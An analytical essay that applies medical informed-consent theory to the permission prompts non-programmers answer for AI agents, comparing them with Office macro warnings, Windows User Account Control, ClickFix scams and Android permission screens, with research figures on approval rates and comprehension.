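# Informed Consent for Code-Execution Permissions When the Approver Is Not a Programmer

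## Permission prompts and the elements of informed consent

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that carries out tasks by issuing commands and using other software. Many agents run code on their users' own computers, and the companies that make them usually design them to stop before certain actions and display a dialog where the user can allow or deny the action. This dialog is called a permission prompt, and the person who answers it is the approver. Permission prompts come from programming tools, whose users could generally read the command in front of them. Many approvers today are non-programmers, meaning they cannot tell what code will do by reading it, but software makers still treat their click as permission. Medicine has a stricter standard for permission, called informed consent, and people have debated what it requires for about fifty years.

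### From the request to the click

Suppose a woman asks an agent to delete the old installers in her downloads folder and tidy the rest. The agent's language model can only produce text, so it writes a command in a format that the surrounding software recognises as a request to run code. The software then checks the request against its settings. It usually runs a command that lists file names immediately, but it usually halts one that deletes files and shows the user a prompt. Products differ in how much the prompt shows. It might display the line `find ~/Downloads -type f -mtime +180 -delete` above two buttons, and it might include a sentence about the command.

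If she presses Allow, the software passes the command to the operating system, which runs it under her account. The system checks that she has the right to delete these files, which she does because they are hers, but nothing checks whether she meant to delete them. The result goes back to the model as more text, the model writes its next command, and so on until the task ends.

This line deletes every file in the folder and its subfolders that has not changed for about six months. That includes the old installers and the scan of a lease that she filed in a subfolder last winter, and none of these files go to the trash first. A programmer might catch that, given a minute, but some programmers would miss a worse variant that has the same words in a different order. The `find` program processes its instructions from left to right, so if `-delete` comes before the age condition, the command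 deletes everything in the folder, including new files.

Some products run code in an isolated environment instead of directly on the user's machine. This protects the rest of the computer but does little to protect a folder the user has opened to the agent. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warns in its help pages that isolation does not change what Claude can do with access the user has granted.

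Office workers now meet such prompts because agents built for programmers turned out to be good at office work. Developers soon used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, "for almost everything else", according to a company launch announcement quoted by SmarterX. So Anthropic built Claude Cowork, which it launched in January 2026. Syracuse University's *Claude Cowork* describes the product as the architecture of Claude Code in a more approachable interface for non-coding tasks, such as assembling an expense report from photographs of receipts or reorganizing a downloads folder. Anthropic promises on its product page, also titled *Claude Cowork*, that deleting anything needs the user's approval, and gives examples for marketing, sales and legal teams. At the launch, ITPro reported, Anthropic also advised people to consider confining the agent to a single folder and to keep separate backups,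 because it could take "potentially destructive actions".

### The elements, applied to the click

Bioethicists commonly divide informed consent into five elements: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and consent. In *Informed Consent*, Beauchamp and Faden (1995) report and criticise the usual reading, which treats the list as a definition: a person gives informed consent if and only if the disclosure is thorough and the other four elements are present. They think the list is useful for cataloguing the parts of informed consent but is a poor definition. They prefer a longer list that adds a professional's recommendation and separates deciding on a plan from authorizing someone to carry it out.

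They also distinguish two meanings of informed consent. The first is autonomous authorization, in which a person intentionally authorizes something with substantial understanding and without substantial control by others. The second is effective consent, which is any approval that satisfies an institution's rules. A thoughtful fifteen-year-old can autonomously authorize an operation without giving legally valid consent, while an adult who signs a form without reading it gives effective consent but does not autonomously authorize the operation.

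A click on Allow is effective consent because the software's rules count it as consent. Whether it is also an autonomous authorization depends on what the approver understood. In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent*, Faden and Beauchamp (1986) distinguish understanding that one is authorizing something from understanding what one is authorizing. The woman with the downloads folder probably knows that the agent will proceed on her say-so, but she may know nothing else about what she is authorizing.

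Batya Friedman, Edward Felten and Lynette Millett applied the elements of informed consent to software, using browser cookies, the small files by which websites recognise a returning visitor, as their test case. Their paper *Cookies and web browser design* sets out criteria for informed consent online and traces Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer through five years of design changes from 1995. They found that the browsers had improved, and they proposed remedies for six remaining problems. Their model keeps the medical elements and calls the last one agreement. Its design principles, which UXP2's *Model for Informed Consent Online* lists, include avoiding jargon and offering choices "in terms of potential effects rather than in terms of technical mechanisms", which a prompt that shows only a raw command does not do.

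The line on the screen accurately states every step the computer will take, but in medicine accuracy is not enough for disclosure. Nir Eyal's *Informed Consent*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, counts a prognosis in obscure Latin as a form of deceit when the doctor uses it to keep the patient hopeful, and even when the doctor only wants to impress but can foresee that the patient will not understand. A company that shows shell commands to a sales team can also foresee that the team will not understand them. The line is also incomplete, because it gives a rule for choosing files without naming them. Which files match the rule depends on what is in the folder that day, so even a programmer who understands the command perfectly does not learn about the lease.

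Permission prompts fail on comprehension as well as disclosure, and the approver's click hides that failure. In a paper on privacy policies, Ma, Rajtmajer and colleagues (2026) take up legal scholars' proposal for "demonstrably informed consent", which requires the designer of a consent mechanism to produce reliable evidence that people understood the terms that matter. A single click is not such evidence, whether it comes at the end of a long policy or under a short command.

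Permission prompts largely meet the requirement that consent be voluntary. Most philosophers define coercion, roughly, as a threat to make someone seriously worse off unless she consents, and no prompt does that. The approver does face a milder pressure, because the work stops until she answers and Allow is the button that restarts it. In *Bridging the Gap in Computer Security Warnings*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues observe that when one option lets people continue unhindered, they might choose it every time, especially if they do not really understand the risk.

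In medical ethics, competence means the capacity to understand and decide, which an ordinary adult has. A lawyer who cannot read shell commands is still a competent approver, just as a patient who knows no anatomy is still a competent patient. So if the lawyer doesn't understand a permission prompt, the fault lies with the disclosure, which whoever writes the prompt can improve.

The remaining element, authorization, raises a subtler problem. O'Neill (2003), in *Some limits of informed consent*, treats consent as a propositional attitude. Like believing or hoping, it attaches to a description of an act, and it does not automatically extend to other descriptions of the same act or to the act's consequences. A person who consents to A without seeing that A entails B has not necessarily consented to B. O'Neill's example is Alder Hey, an English hospital where some parents had agreed to the removal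 of tissue and objected that they had never agreed to the removal of organs. O'Neill writes that the parents were right as a point of logic, even though organs are composed of tissue.

The owner of the lease could make the same complaint about both her request and her approval. She asked for tidying, which turned out to involve deletion by age. Then she allowed a line of code that she could understand only as something like "the next step of the tidying". She consented to it under that description, but not under the description "delete the lease".

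### Why surgery is different

The natural objection is that nobody holds surgery to this standard. A patient can validly consent to a hip replacement without knowing how to perform one. Eyal recalls that one of Plato's characters mocks the doctor who lectures a sick man, since the patient "does not want to be made a doctor, but to get well". If a patient can consent without understanding surgical technique, an approver should be able to consent without understanding shell syntax.

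The objection is correct about technique, but it leaves out what the patient is told. Before invasive care, as before a clinical trial, she normally receives an explanation of the purpose, risks, benefits and alternatives. In Britain, the Supreme Court set out the doctor's duty in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire*, a case about a mother whose doctor had not warned her that her baby's shoulders might stick during birth. According to the official summary at The National Archives (2015), a doctor must take reasonable care that the patient knows the material risks of a treatment and the reasonable alternatives to it. A risk is material if it would probably matter to a reasonable person in her place, or if the doctor knows or ought to know that it would matter to her in particular. The court also required a dialogue between doctor and patient. *Update on the UK law on consent* quotes its warning against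 "bombarding the patient with technical information" beyond her grasp. Doctors also could not wait for questions, since a patient may not know that there is anything to ask about.

In the downloads folder example, the woman knows the purpose because she set it. The material risks are that some of the files are documents and that deletion is permanent. One alternative is to move the files to an archive folder. She can weigh all of this without knowing `find` syntax, but a prompt that shows only the command and the options Allow and Deny includes none of it.

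The patient also relies on people she never meets. Other professionals trained and licensed her surgeon, regulators can strike the surgeon off, and a court can award damages, so her consent does not also have to serve as a check on the surgery. The approver of a permission prompt has two jobs. She must say whether she wants the outcome, which only she can do, and she must inspect the command for mistakes, which in a hospital would be the profession's job. Eyal writes that the need for robust consent is greater the riskier the intervention and the more "conflicted and unsupervised the practitioner". When the approver is the agent's main supervisor, her consent must therefore be better informed the less anyone else checks the command, even though she is the person least able to check it. Agents do have other checks. Anthropic scans the untrusted content that reaches Claude for hidden instructions,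 and in one mode Claude reviews each action for safety before it runs.

Medical consent often falls short in practice. *Consent-GPT*, an article on whether chatbots could take over part of the process, describes surgical consent as typically having two phases. The surgeon first discusses options and values with the patient. A second session, which hospitals often delegate to junior doctors, covers the specifics and ends in a signature. Many of the forms lack adequate information or use language that patients find hard. In a 1982 survey that Beauchamp and Faden cite, only 26 percent of American physicians mentioned the patient giving permission or agreeing to treatment when asked what informed consent meant. Most seemed to think it meant giving patients information. A permission prompt resembles the signature without the earlier conversation, and a designer who believes that showing the command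 is enough makes the same mistake as those physicians, treating disclosure as consent.

Some philosophers hold that consent is valid if the other party gave the person a fair opportunity to understand, whether or not she took it. This view would excuse a company whose clear explanation a user ignored, but not one that showed a raw command to someone who cannot read code, because she had little or no opportunity to understand it. Another defence appeals to waiver. Patients may tell the doctor to decide for them, and a busy person may tell an agent to do whatever it thinks best. Bioethicists tend to accept waivers that the patient can take back and to disapprove of blanket ones. A patient who waives a decision hands it to a doctor with duties towards her, while a user who leaves it to an agent may not be handing it to any particular person.

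### Why more disclosure is not the cure

Adding detail to a prompt can make consent harder to obtain. In her paper, O'Neill argues that excessive or technical detail will eventually overtax even the most energetic patient and undermine the possibility of informed consent, while a description that is too vague may fail to legitimate anything. Any description can be made more specific, so there is no natural stopping point. In *How to rethink informed consent*, a chapter of their 2007 book, Manson and O'Neill trace part of the problem to a picture of information as something that flows through a conduit from sender to receiver. This picture draws attention to the message and away from the act of communicating. Someone who holds it will count a command as communicated once it is on the screen.

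Agent makers already face O'Neill's dilemma. Anthropic's guide to Claude's browser extension describes two modes. In one, the user approves a whole plan and Claude then acts independently within it, checking back before certain sensitive steps. In the other, the user approves each action. The plan is easy to read but may cover steps the user never pictured. Approving each action makes consent specific, but it invites the box-ticking that O'Neill expects from long consent forms.

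O'Neill proposes giving people a limited amount of accurate and relevant information, an easy way to get more, and an easy way to withdraw consent, rather than searching for the right amount of detail. Being able to get more information lets people check that nobody is deceiving them, and being able to withdraw consent lets them check that nobody is coercing them. She admits that withdrawing consent can't undo some procedures, such as removing an appendix. It also can't undo a deletion that bypasses the trash.

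Asking for consent can also be unnecessary or ineffective. Doctors draw blood without forms or lectures because the risk is slight, and by the same reasoning an agent that lists the names in a folder hardly needs a prompt. Eyal gives the example of studies that use anonymized health records. The main danger there is a breach of data security, which is serious but too technical for most patients to assess, so asking for their consent may protect them very little. He suggests legal and technical safeguards instead. Much of what a non-programmer sees in a raw command is also too technical for them to assess.

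### How a warning fails

Theories of consent describe a good approval but explain little about the few seconds in which someone looks at a dialog. Security researchers have borrowed from the study of warnings to fill this gap. Wogalter's Communication-Human Information Processing model follows a warning from its source to a receiver, who must complete several mental steps before any behaviour changes. Cranor (2008), in *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop*, adapted the model to computer security. In plain terms, a person has to notice the message, read it, understand it, believe it and act on it, and a failure at any stage can make the warning ineffective.

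Users notice permission prompts because the prompts block the task. By contrast, an eye-tracking study that Cranor cites found that most users never even tried to look for the padlock in a browser window. Users may not read the prompts, though, because people pay less attention to a message the more often they have seen it, an effect called habituation, which experiments on browser warnings have since measured. Cranor also separates understanding a message from knowing what to do about it. An approver may understand that a command deletes files but not know whether Deny will cancel the deletion, end the whole task or make the agent try another way. False alarms make people less likely to believe warnings, and when prompts appear for harmless commands all day, nearly every prompt is a false alarm. People may also fail to act on warnings they fully understand. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues note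 that experts dismiss such warnings because they find them unimportant.

Cranor added a capabilities component to Wogalter's model after observing that security failures sometimes happen because people face tasks they cannot complete. A non-programmer shown a raw command is an example. She advises designers to ask, before they word a prompt, whether the user has expertise or information that would lead to a better decision than software could make. If not, they should automate the decision or choose a sensible default. Early antivirus programs, for example, asked about every virus they detected, while later ones quarantine the file. She would keep people involved when they know something about the context that a computer cannot easily capture. This fits the approver's two jobs. Software might well check the order of the terms in a `find` command, but only the woman knows that she needs the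 lease. Cranor offers the framework as a checklist, not a precise model of the mind, and she left its validation to later work.

### Two approval rates

A warning advises against something, so researchers can score it by adherence, the share of people who follow the advice. A permission prompt often contains no advice, and the right answer is usually Allow, since users want most of the actions it holds up. Scoring a prompt therefore takes two measures: the unsafe approval rate, which is the share of harmful or forbidden requests that approvers allow, and the legitimate approval rate, which is the share of harmless, wanted requests that they allow.

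Either number is misleading on its own. An approver who denies every request has an unsafe approval rate of zero but makes the agent useless. The following example compares four approvers on an invented batch of 100 requests, 10 of them harmful and 90 wanted.

| Approver | Unsafe approval rate | Legitimate approval rate | Correct answers out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denies everything | 0% | 0% | 10 |
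| Allows everything | 100% | 100% | 90 |
| Allows 60% of each kind, without reading | 60% | 60% | 58 |
| Tells most harmful requests from wanted ones | 20% | 90% | 89 |

The last column shows why counting correct answers is not enough. The approver who allows everything outscores the one who pays attention, 90 to 89, only because harmful requests are rare. The gap between an approver's approval rates for wanted and harmful requests does distinguish the two. If a click does not depend on the content of the request, approval is equally likely for both kinds of request, so the gap is zero however cautious or careless the approver is.

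The same arithmetic applies to any redesign of a prompt. Suppose a red border and a sterner sentence cut approvals of unsafe requests from 90 to 60 percent. If approvals of legitimate requests also fell from 90 to 60 percent, the new design has made people more nervous but no better at telling unsafe requests from legitimate ones, even though the first figure alone would look like a large gain in safety.

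Even a wide gap does not show that approvers understood the commands. An approver who denies the deletion because `-mtime` looks sinister scores the same as one who realised that the lease would be deleted. To tell them apart, a researcher has to ask each of them, before the command runs, what they expect it to do.

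## Windows macro warnings and User Account Control

Office workers and home users had to approve code they could not read long before AI agents existed. In the 1990s, Microsoft Word began prompting them to choose whether to run macros, small programs stored inside documents. About a decade later, User Account Control in Windows Vista prompted them to choose whether a program could change system-wide settings. Microsoft rewrote both prompts several times and eventually showed them much less often.

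### What the macro warning left out

A macro is a small program inside a document that automates repetitive work, such as formatting a weekly report. Most Office macros use a programming language called Visual Basic for Applications (VBA), and some start running as soon as a reader opens the file. Virus writers took advantage of this to create macro viruses, which copy themselves from one document to another. The first came to light in the summer of 1995, according to Microsoft's *WD97*, a support article for Word 97. Some macro viruses could destroy files, while others were only a nuisance. Microsoft's *WD*, a list of frequently asked questions, describes one that shuffled three words and then inserted "WAZZU" at random places.

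Word 97 responded by showing a dialog before the document opened. Microsoft's *WD97* (1998), another support article, reproduces its text. The dialog first warned users that the document contained macros or customizations and that some macros contain viruses. It then told them to click Enable Macros if they were sure the document came from "a trusted source" and Disable Macros if they were unsure.

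The dialog appeared whenever Word found macros, regardless of what they did, because Office could detect macro code but, as O'Reilly's *Office 2000 Security* explains, could not determine whether it was dangerous. Microsoft therefore left that decision to the person opening the document, who had even less information about the code than Word had.

The dialog also replaced the question about the code with a question about its source, which sounds easier but often has a misleading answer. Macro viruses spread through the documents of honest people who don't know they have them, so a spreadsheet from the accounts department can carry one even though the source is trusted. To answer correctly, the reader needed to know who wrote the macro, whether anything had altered it since, and what it would do on her machine, but the dialog included none of this information.

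Many of the warnings were also false alarms. Deleting a document's macros left some storage components behind, and Word 97 detected these and warned about a file that no longer contained macros. In the FAQ, a user who shares no files and downloads nothing wants Word to stop prompting him "all the time". Microsoft told him which box to clear to stop the prompts but recommended leaving it ticked.

Word 2000 had a reworded warning that, according to Microsoft's *WD2000*, told users it was always safe to disable macros, but that they might lose some functionality if the macros were legitimate. This was better disclosure because it gave a consequence of saying no. Users still had to guess whether the macros were legitimate, and they could not tell which functions they would lose until they tried to use them.

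### Signatures as a substitute for reading

Office 2000 also gave users a way to decide whether to trust a macro without looking at its code. The author could sign the macro digitally, and Office could check the signature. As Microsoft's *What Is a Digital Certificate?* explains, the author's computer runs an algorithm over the code to produce a number that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the code. It then encrypts that number with a private key, which only the author should have. The recipient's computer uses the matching public key, which comes with the file in a certificate, to confirm that the number still fits the code. A company called a certificate authority investigates the author's identity and issues the certificate for a fee.

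A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed the code and that nobody has changed it since. If the certificate authority did its job, the signature also links the key to a real person or company. It does not show that the code is harmless, that it works properly or that the recipient wants what it does. Microsoft promised in its article that signed code came from a reliable source, but a certificate authority checks the publisher's identity, not its reliability.

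Even the name on a certificate could be false. Office came with a tool that let people sign their own macros by creating a certificate in any name. A virus writer could use it to sign as "Microsoft Corp.", though Office would then display a warning that nobody had authenticated the publisher. Users therefore had to tell a real certificate from a homemade one, which is easier than reading VBA but still needs explaining.

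Signing also changed the scope of the user's consent. Under the High security level, the default in Word 2000, Office silently disabled unsigned macros. For a signed macro from a new publisher, it displayed a dialog, but the Enable Macros button stayed grey until the user ticked a box to always trust macros from that source. The user could not approve a macro just once, and had to create a standing rule (a decision made in advance about a whole class of actions) that also covered code the publisher had not yet written. Trusting a publisher still covers future code today. Microsoft's current documentation, *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office*, warns that every macro validly signed with the trusted certificate will run, and that the trust applies across Windows as well as in Office.

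Signatures let Microsoft ask users fewer questions. Office XP, released in 2001, made High the default macro security level in all its applications. In an interview published by Microsoft (2002), Jeanne Sheldon, who directed engineering support for Office, said that this gave people security without a decision "that's really impossible for the average user to make". She added that knowing and trusting the sender was not enough, because someone who forwards a file may not know what macros are in it. By January 2002, Microsoft had publicly accepted the main objection to the macro warning, about twenty years before it removed the Enable button.

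### How the question came back

The strict default did not suit every company, because many useful macros were unsigned. Microsoft's *Overview of security in the 2007 Office system* (2009) reports that most IT departments asked employees to decide, as a compromise between blocking macros and allowing them. Most employees dismissed the warning to get to the document. They usually did not distinguish internal files from risky ones from the internet, and they enabled macros in both. This suggests a gap close to zero between the two approval rates, although Microsoft gives no figures.

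*Office 2007 Sikkerhed*, a set of slides by Priskorn, a Microsoft specialist in Denmark, lists complaints that Office 2003 forced too many decisions on users, gave them too little information, and encouraged them to lower their security settings. To address these complaints, Office 2007 made the safe decision first, then notified users and let them reverse it.

The document opened at once with its macros disabled, and a bar above the text showed that Office had blocked some content. Readers could ignore the bar unless they needed the macros, in which case they could click it, read an explanation of the risk and enable them. The old dialog had pressured people by making them decide before they could start work, and the bar removed that pressure. People now decided after seeing the document, when they had a better idea of whether they needed the macros. They still learned nothing about what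 the macros would do. The new default also let anyone enable unsigned macros, which the High setting had blocked outright.

Attackers designed documents to persuade readers to enable macros. Sophos' *That didn't last! Microsoft turns off the Office security* describes files whose visible text gave a plausible reason for doing so and often included an arrow showing where to click. Readers saw instructions from both Microsoft and the attacker, and the attacker's were more specific. In 2016 Microsoft gave administrators a setting that blocked macros in files from the internet. Microsoft acknowledged in *New feature in Office 2016 can block macros and help prevent infection* that infections were still increasing.

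### Microsoft withdraws the question

In February 2022 Microsoft announced that it would make this kind of block the default for everyone using Office on Windows. The block relies on a label called the Mark of the Web, which Windows attaches to files that come from the internet, including email attachments. When a user opens a marked file, Office disables its macros unless the file qualifies as trusted, for example because the user or her employer has approved its location or publisher.

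The old yellow-bar message, headed "Security Warning", had an Enable Content button. The new one is headed "Security Risk" and has only a Learn More button, which leads to an article about the dangers of macros and how to enable them if necessary. To run the macros, the user has to close the document, open the file's Properties dialog and tick a box marked Unblock, so Microsoft no longer offers the choice to people who aren't looking for it.

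Microsoft said it disabled VBA macros by default because attackers commonly used them to deliver malware and ransomware. According to TechTarget's *Microsoft disables VBA macros by default*, Tristan Davis, a manager on the Office team, wrote that the company wanted to make it harder to trick users into running malicious code. Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, which buys reports of software flaws, told TechTarget that the change would benefit end users because history showed they would click on any warning dialog.

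A preview group received the block in April 2022, but Microsoft withdrew it in early July, saying only that it was "rolling back this change" because of feedback, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Office will block macros from the web by default* (2022). The Record's *Hacker use of Microsoft macros plummeted after default block* attributes the reversal to complaints from some customers and says that security experts heavily criticised the decision to withdraw the block. Microsoft resumed the rollout on July 27 with fuller instructions for administrators. The slowest of the main business update channels received the block in January 2023.

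Attackers had already begun to change their methods. Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* (2022) reports that the use of macro-enabled attachments in the email campaigns its researchers analysed fell by about 66 percent between October 2021 and June 2022. Computer Weekly reports that just under 70 campaigns used VBA macros in October 2021 and just over 21 did in June 2022.

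The period these figures cover ends a month before the general rollout, when only preview users had the block, although the figures are often read as showing its effect. A separate block on an older kind of Excel macro, which Microsoft had announced in October 2021, may account for part of the fall. The rest looks like preparation by criminals who had read the February announcement. The figures also count attempts, so they don't directly measure how many people's computers escaped infection.

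Over the same months, campaigns using container files and Windows shortcuts rose by nearly 175 percent. A container, such as a ZIP archive, is a single file that holds others. Windows marks a downloaded container, but the document inside might not inherit the mark. Proofpoint notes that the victim must still enable the macros in such a document, so she sees the old message with its button. Other containers held malicious programs that needed no macros. Removing one bad question closed the easiest route, and attackers moved to others, some of which also required the user's approval.

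### User Account Control

While the Office team was trying to prompt users less often, the Windows team introduced a new prompt. Until Windows Vista, most home computers had a single account with full administrative rights, so any program the user started could alter the whole system. User Account Control (UAC) limited what such an account could do by default. *User Account Control*, an October 2008 post by Fathi, the Microsoft vice president responsible for the core of Windows, describes how it works. When an administrator logs in, Windows issues two sets of credentials, one with ordinary rights and one with full rights. Programs run with the ordinary set. If a program needs full rights, for instance to install software or turn off the firewall, Windows dims the screen and asks the user to approve. The dimmed screen is a separate desktop that other programs cannot reach, which prevents malware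 from imitating the dialog or pressing the button itself.

A person who approves a User Account Control prompt for an installer lets it make system-level changes, but the prompt does not list them. Someone who has just downloaded a game cannot tell from the prompt whether the installer will also add something else.

Microsoft tracked how people responded to User Account Control prompts through anonymous usage reports that many customers had agreed to send. In Vista's first months, people saw at least one prompt in half of their sessions, with a session lasting from logon to logoff or 24 hours, whichever was shorter. By August 2008, the share had fallen to a third. Home users with administrator accounts approved 89 percent of prompts in the original Vista and 91 percent after its first major update.

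These rates alone do not show that people were careless, because Fathi does not separate harmful requests from harmless ones. His laboratory result is more telling, since only 13 percent of participants could say specifically why they were seeing a UAC dialog, and some did not remember seeing one. Fathi does not say how many people took part or what they knew about computers. He wrote that Microsoft was concerned users were "responding out of habit".

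Outside researchers found similar confusion about the system behind the prompts. *Do Windows Users Follow the Principle of Least Privilege?* (Sara Motiee, Kirstie Hawkey and Konstantin Beznosov, 2010) combined a user study with interviews about people's everyday use of Windows Vista and Windows 7. All 45 participants used an administrator account. The researchers judged that 69 percent did not apply UAC correctly, and 91 percent were unaware of the benefits of an account with fewer rights or the risks of one with more. They mainly knew that limited accounts stopped them from doing things. Most participants were therefore answering UAC prompts without knowing why Windows separates ordinary rights from administrative ones.

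UAC did succeed in changing how developers wrote software. Much Windows software demanded administrative rights it didn't need, and UAC now made each such program interrupt its users with prompts. As developers rewrote their products, the number of different programs and tasks that triggered prompts fell from 775,312 to 168,149. Microsoft came to defend UAC partly on these grounds. Microsoft's *User Account Control*, an article in the company's technical magazine, says that the prompt's main purpose was convenience rather than security. Without it, the article says, people would have had to switch to an administrator account for certain tasks, and most would have stayed there, leaving developers with no reason to change. On this account, the prompts improved the software people ran, and it mattered less whether anyone understood them.

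Fathi writes that Windows 7 reduced the number of prompts because customers found them frequent and confusing, and because the unnecessary ones made the critical ones harder to notice. Windows itself caused about 40 percent of all prompts. Some prompts appeared immediately after a similar warning from Internet Explorer, so people answered twice for one download. Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)*, a follow-up post from January 2009, described four levels, from a prompt for every system change to no prompts. Under the new default, users saw a prompt when a program tried to make changes, but no longer when they changed Windows settings themselves.

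This spares people from confirming what they have just told the computer to do. It also requires Windows to distinguish a person's actions from a program's. One reader asked in the comments whether malware could get past the new default by simulating the user's input.

Microsoft also redesigned the dialog. In its own tests of new designs, 83 percent of participants could give specific details about why the prompt had appeared, compared with 13 percent for Vista's dialog. Participants liked that the new designs showed where a file came from and highlighted verified publishers. Fathi gives no details showing whether the two tests were comparable, but a difference of 70 points suggests that Vista's wording caused some of the confusion. Microsoft did not report testing whether participants could predict what a program would do with administrative rights, which is harder than explaining why a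 prompt appeared.

### Commands that people paste themselves

Macro blocking and UAC both intervene when a file or program tries to do something. In the past few years, scammers have increasingly persuaded people to run commands themselves, using a technique security companies call ClickFix. A web page presents a false problem, such as an error or a test to prove that the visitor is human, and gives a few steps to solve it, in which the visitor pastes a line of text into a part of the operating system that runs commands.

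The victim authorizes the command directly by entering it, but in O'Neill's terms she consents to it only under the description "prove that I am human". The technique also gets around the Office block because it doesn't require a document for Windows to mark.

Apple responded in 2026 with a warning in macOS 26.4. When a user pastes a suspicious command into Terminal, the Mac's command-line application, the system can stop the paste and explain that scammers often give out such instructions. The user can still choose to paste it. This warning improves on the Word 97 dialog because it describes a situation the user can recognise without understanding the command. But it shares a weakness with the Enable Content button, because a scammer can add a step telling the user to continue.

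### The case for asking

Blocking macros by default disrupts ordinary work. Finance departments run macros in shared spreadsheets, and some business systems regularly send out reports that contain them. Microsoft warns in its documentation that the 2022 block can also stop macros in files on a company's own network, for example if staff open a shared folder by its IP address. The legitimate approval rate then falls because users have no chance to approve, which is still a loss. The customers whose complaints led to the July pause had a reasonable objection, even if security experts were right to want the block back.

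Some prompts are also useful because the approver can answer them. One Vista user told Microsoft that the prompts were annoying but that it was good they made the children ask for a password. A parent can judge whether a child should install a game without understanding the installer's code. The prompt works in that case because it involves a second person who has a view about the outcome, whereas with most UAC prompts users were only confirming their own actions.

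Somebody must be able to overrule the default, because Office is no better at distinguishing useful macros from harmful ones than it was in 1997. In a large company, this can be an administrator, who can approve particular publishers and folders. SecurityWeek reported in 2022 that administrators can even restore the Enable Content button for the whole organisation. Each exception carries risk. For example, if a company trusts a shared folder, anyone who can save files there can run macros on colleagues' computers.

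Small firms have fewer options because Microsoft offers these central policies only with the enterprise edition of its Office subscription, not with the edition it sells to smaller businesses. If a supplier sends a small shop an order form with macros, the owner must find the Unblock box and decide for herself. She can read on the help page why macros are dangerous in general, but she still won't know what the macros in this form do.

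## Android permission screens and browser certificate warnings

Macro warnings and UAC prompts gave people almost no information about the code they were approving. Android phones showed users a list, mostly in everyday words, of what an app would be able to do before they installed it. Web browsers went further by explaining the danger of a suspicious site and advising people to leave. Most of the research on how people responded to these screens dates from 2011 to 2021, and Google and Mozilla have replaced several of the screens. The participants were mostly members of the public, though a few could probably program, and none was approving an AI agent's command.

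### Reading the list before installing

In 2011 Google did not review Android apps. It relied on permissions, which an app needed to use sensitive parts of the phone such as the camera or the contacts. Android 2.2 defined 134 of them. The last page before installation listed the permissions the app requested. Each had a short label in small type, such as "Read contact data", under a category heading in much larger type, such as "Your personal information". Tapping an entry opened a longer explanation. The user could accept the whole list or cancel the installation.

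Felt, Ha and colleagues, in *Android Permissions* (2012), tested whether this page informed users. They surveyed 308 Android users in the United States and Canada, recruited through in-app advertisements. They also interviewed 25 users from the San Francisco Bay Area in a coffee shop, where participants used their own phones.

The survey measured attention by asking people what they had looked at before their last download, and 17.5 percent ticked permissions. People tend to exaggerate their concern about security, so the researchers also observed participants' behavior in interviews. They introduced themselves as computer science students, did not mention security, and asked each participant to install a coupon-finding app. Once the participant had passed the permissions page, the researchers asked what had been on it. Of 24 participants, four had looked at the permissions. Ten had not looked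 but knew the page listed them, and three of these said they used to look and had stopped. The other ten did not know the list existed.

The researchers showed each survey respondent three warnings from a set of eleven and asked what each one allowed an app to do. An answer counted as right only if the respondent ticked every correct choice and no wrong ones. Only 8 of the 302 people who answered all three questions got them all right, and the average score was 21 percent. About half of all answers included at least one correct choice, so many people knew roughly what a warning was about but not how far the permission went.

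The researchers expected people to do better with an app they knew, so they asked the interview participants to explain the permissions of one they had recently used. On average, 39 percent of the explanations were correct. They then asked whether that app could send text messages without its owner's knowledge. Nine of the 25 answered correctly, which is no better than guessing.

### Why ordinary words failed

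The large headings caused many of the errors, although they were the simplest language on the page. The permission to place phone calls appeared under "Services that cost you money". Of the 83 respondents who saw it, 30 knew the app could place calls, but 27 thought it could charge purchases to their credit card. "Read phone state and identity", which appeared under "Phone calls", let an app read the phone's number and track its owner across apps. Only 4 of 85 respondents got this entirely right, while 37 thought the app could see whom they had called. Several interview participants thought it could listen to their calls.

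Exaggerated fears also do damage, because if every app seems to have alarming powers, people have little reason to read the next app's permission list.

Other labels used plain words but named only a resource, not what an app might do with it. To judge "Full Internet access", a person must know that an app with a connection can send her data to the company that made it. Only 12 of 109 respondents answered the question about this correctly. One participant with no technical training understood "the face value of the words" but not what they meant for the phone. Felt and colleagues recommended describing risks instead of resources, and wrote that "users cannot provide informed consent if they do not realize the risks".

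People also often could not work out what a permission excluded, because that required knowing what the other 133 permissions covered. Of the 21 participants whose app had no permission to send texts, 11 thought it could send them anyway. Some reasoned that an app with network access must be able to send a message. One of the 11 had done a little Android development but was wrong because he did not know whether texting had its own permission.

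People who refused an app because of its permissions did not always understand permissions well. Five of the 25 interview participants could describe deciding against an app for this reason, but two of the five scored very poorly on comprehension, and one of those two could not explain any permission correctly. Only two participants had paid attention to permissions, understood them reasonably well and at some point acted on them.

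The researchers thought a small minority like this might be enough, because experts could use the app's reviews to warn everyone else. Six participants had learned about permissions from user reviews or news reports. This is a reasonable defence of the screen for an app that thousands of people install, but it doesn't help with a command that an agent has just written for one person's downloads folder, because nobody has had a chance to review it.

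### Asking at the moment of use

Android 6.0 replaced the list with separate requests, each of which appears when an app first needs the permission. Felt and colleagues had advised against letting people decide on individual permissions until they understood them better. But the researchers had also complained that the install screen lacked context, and the new timing provided some. If an app requests microphone access when someone presses a record button, the reason is fairly obvious.

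In *Exploring decision making with Android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys* (2017), Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues followed 157 people in the United States for six weeks as they used their own phones and chose their own apps. A research app asked participants for their reasons immediately after many of their decisions, and the researchers did not mention privacy until the final survey.

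Participants accepted 84 percent of requests. For 68 percent of the approvals they explained, they said they wanted a feature that required the permission. About a tenth of the time, they said they had granted a permission partly to make the screen go away. When they refused, the most common reasons were that the app shouldn't need the permission and that it would probably work without it, which are sensible reasons that don't require reading code.

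In a larger study, Cao, Xia and colleagues (2021) observed 1,719 participants in ten countries and regions for 30 days and found that people were more than twice as likely to deny a request they did not expect.

The new requests were less successful at conveying what a permission covered. In about 10 percent of cases, participants in the six-week study said immediately after granting a permission that they minded giving the app that access. In the final survey, the researchers asked participants how comfortable they would be with a particular app having particular information, such as the pictures on their phone, without mentioning that the app already had access to it. Participants answered "not at all comfortable" in 29 percent of cases.

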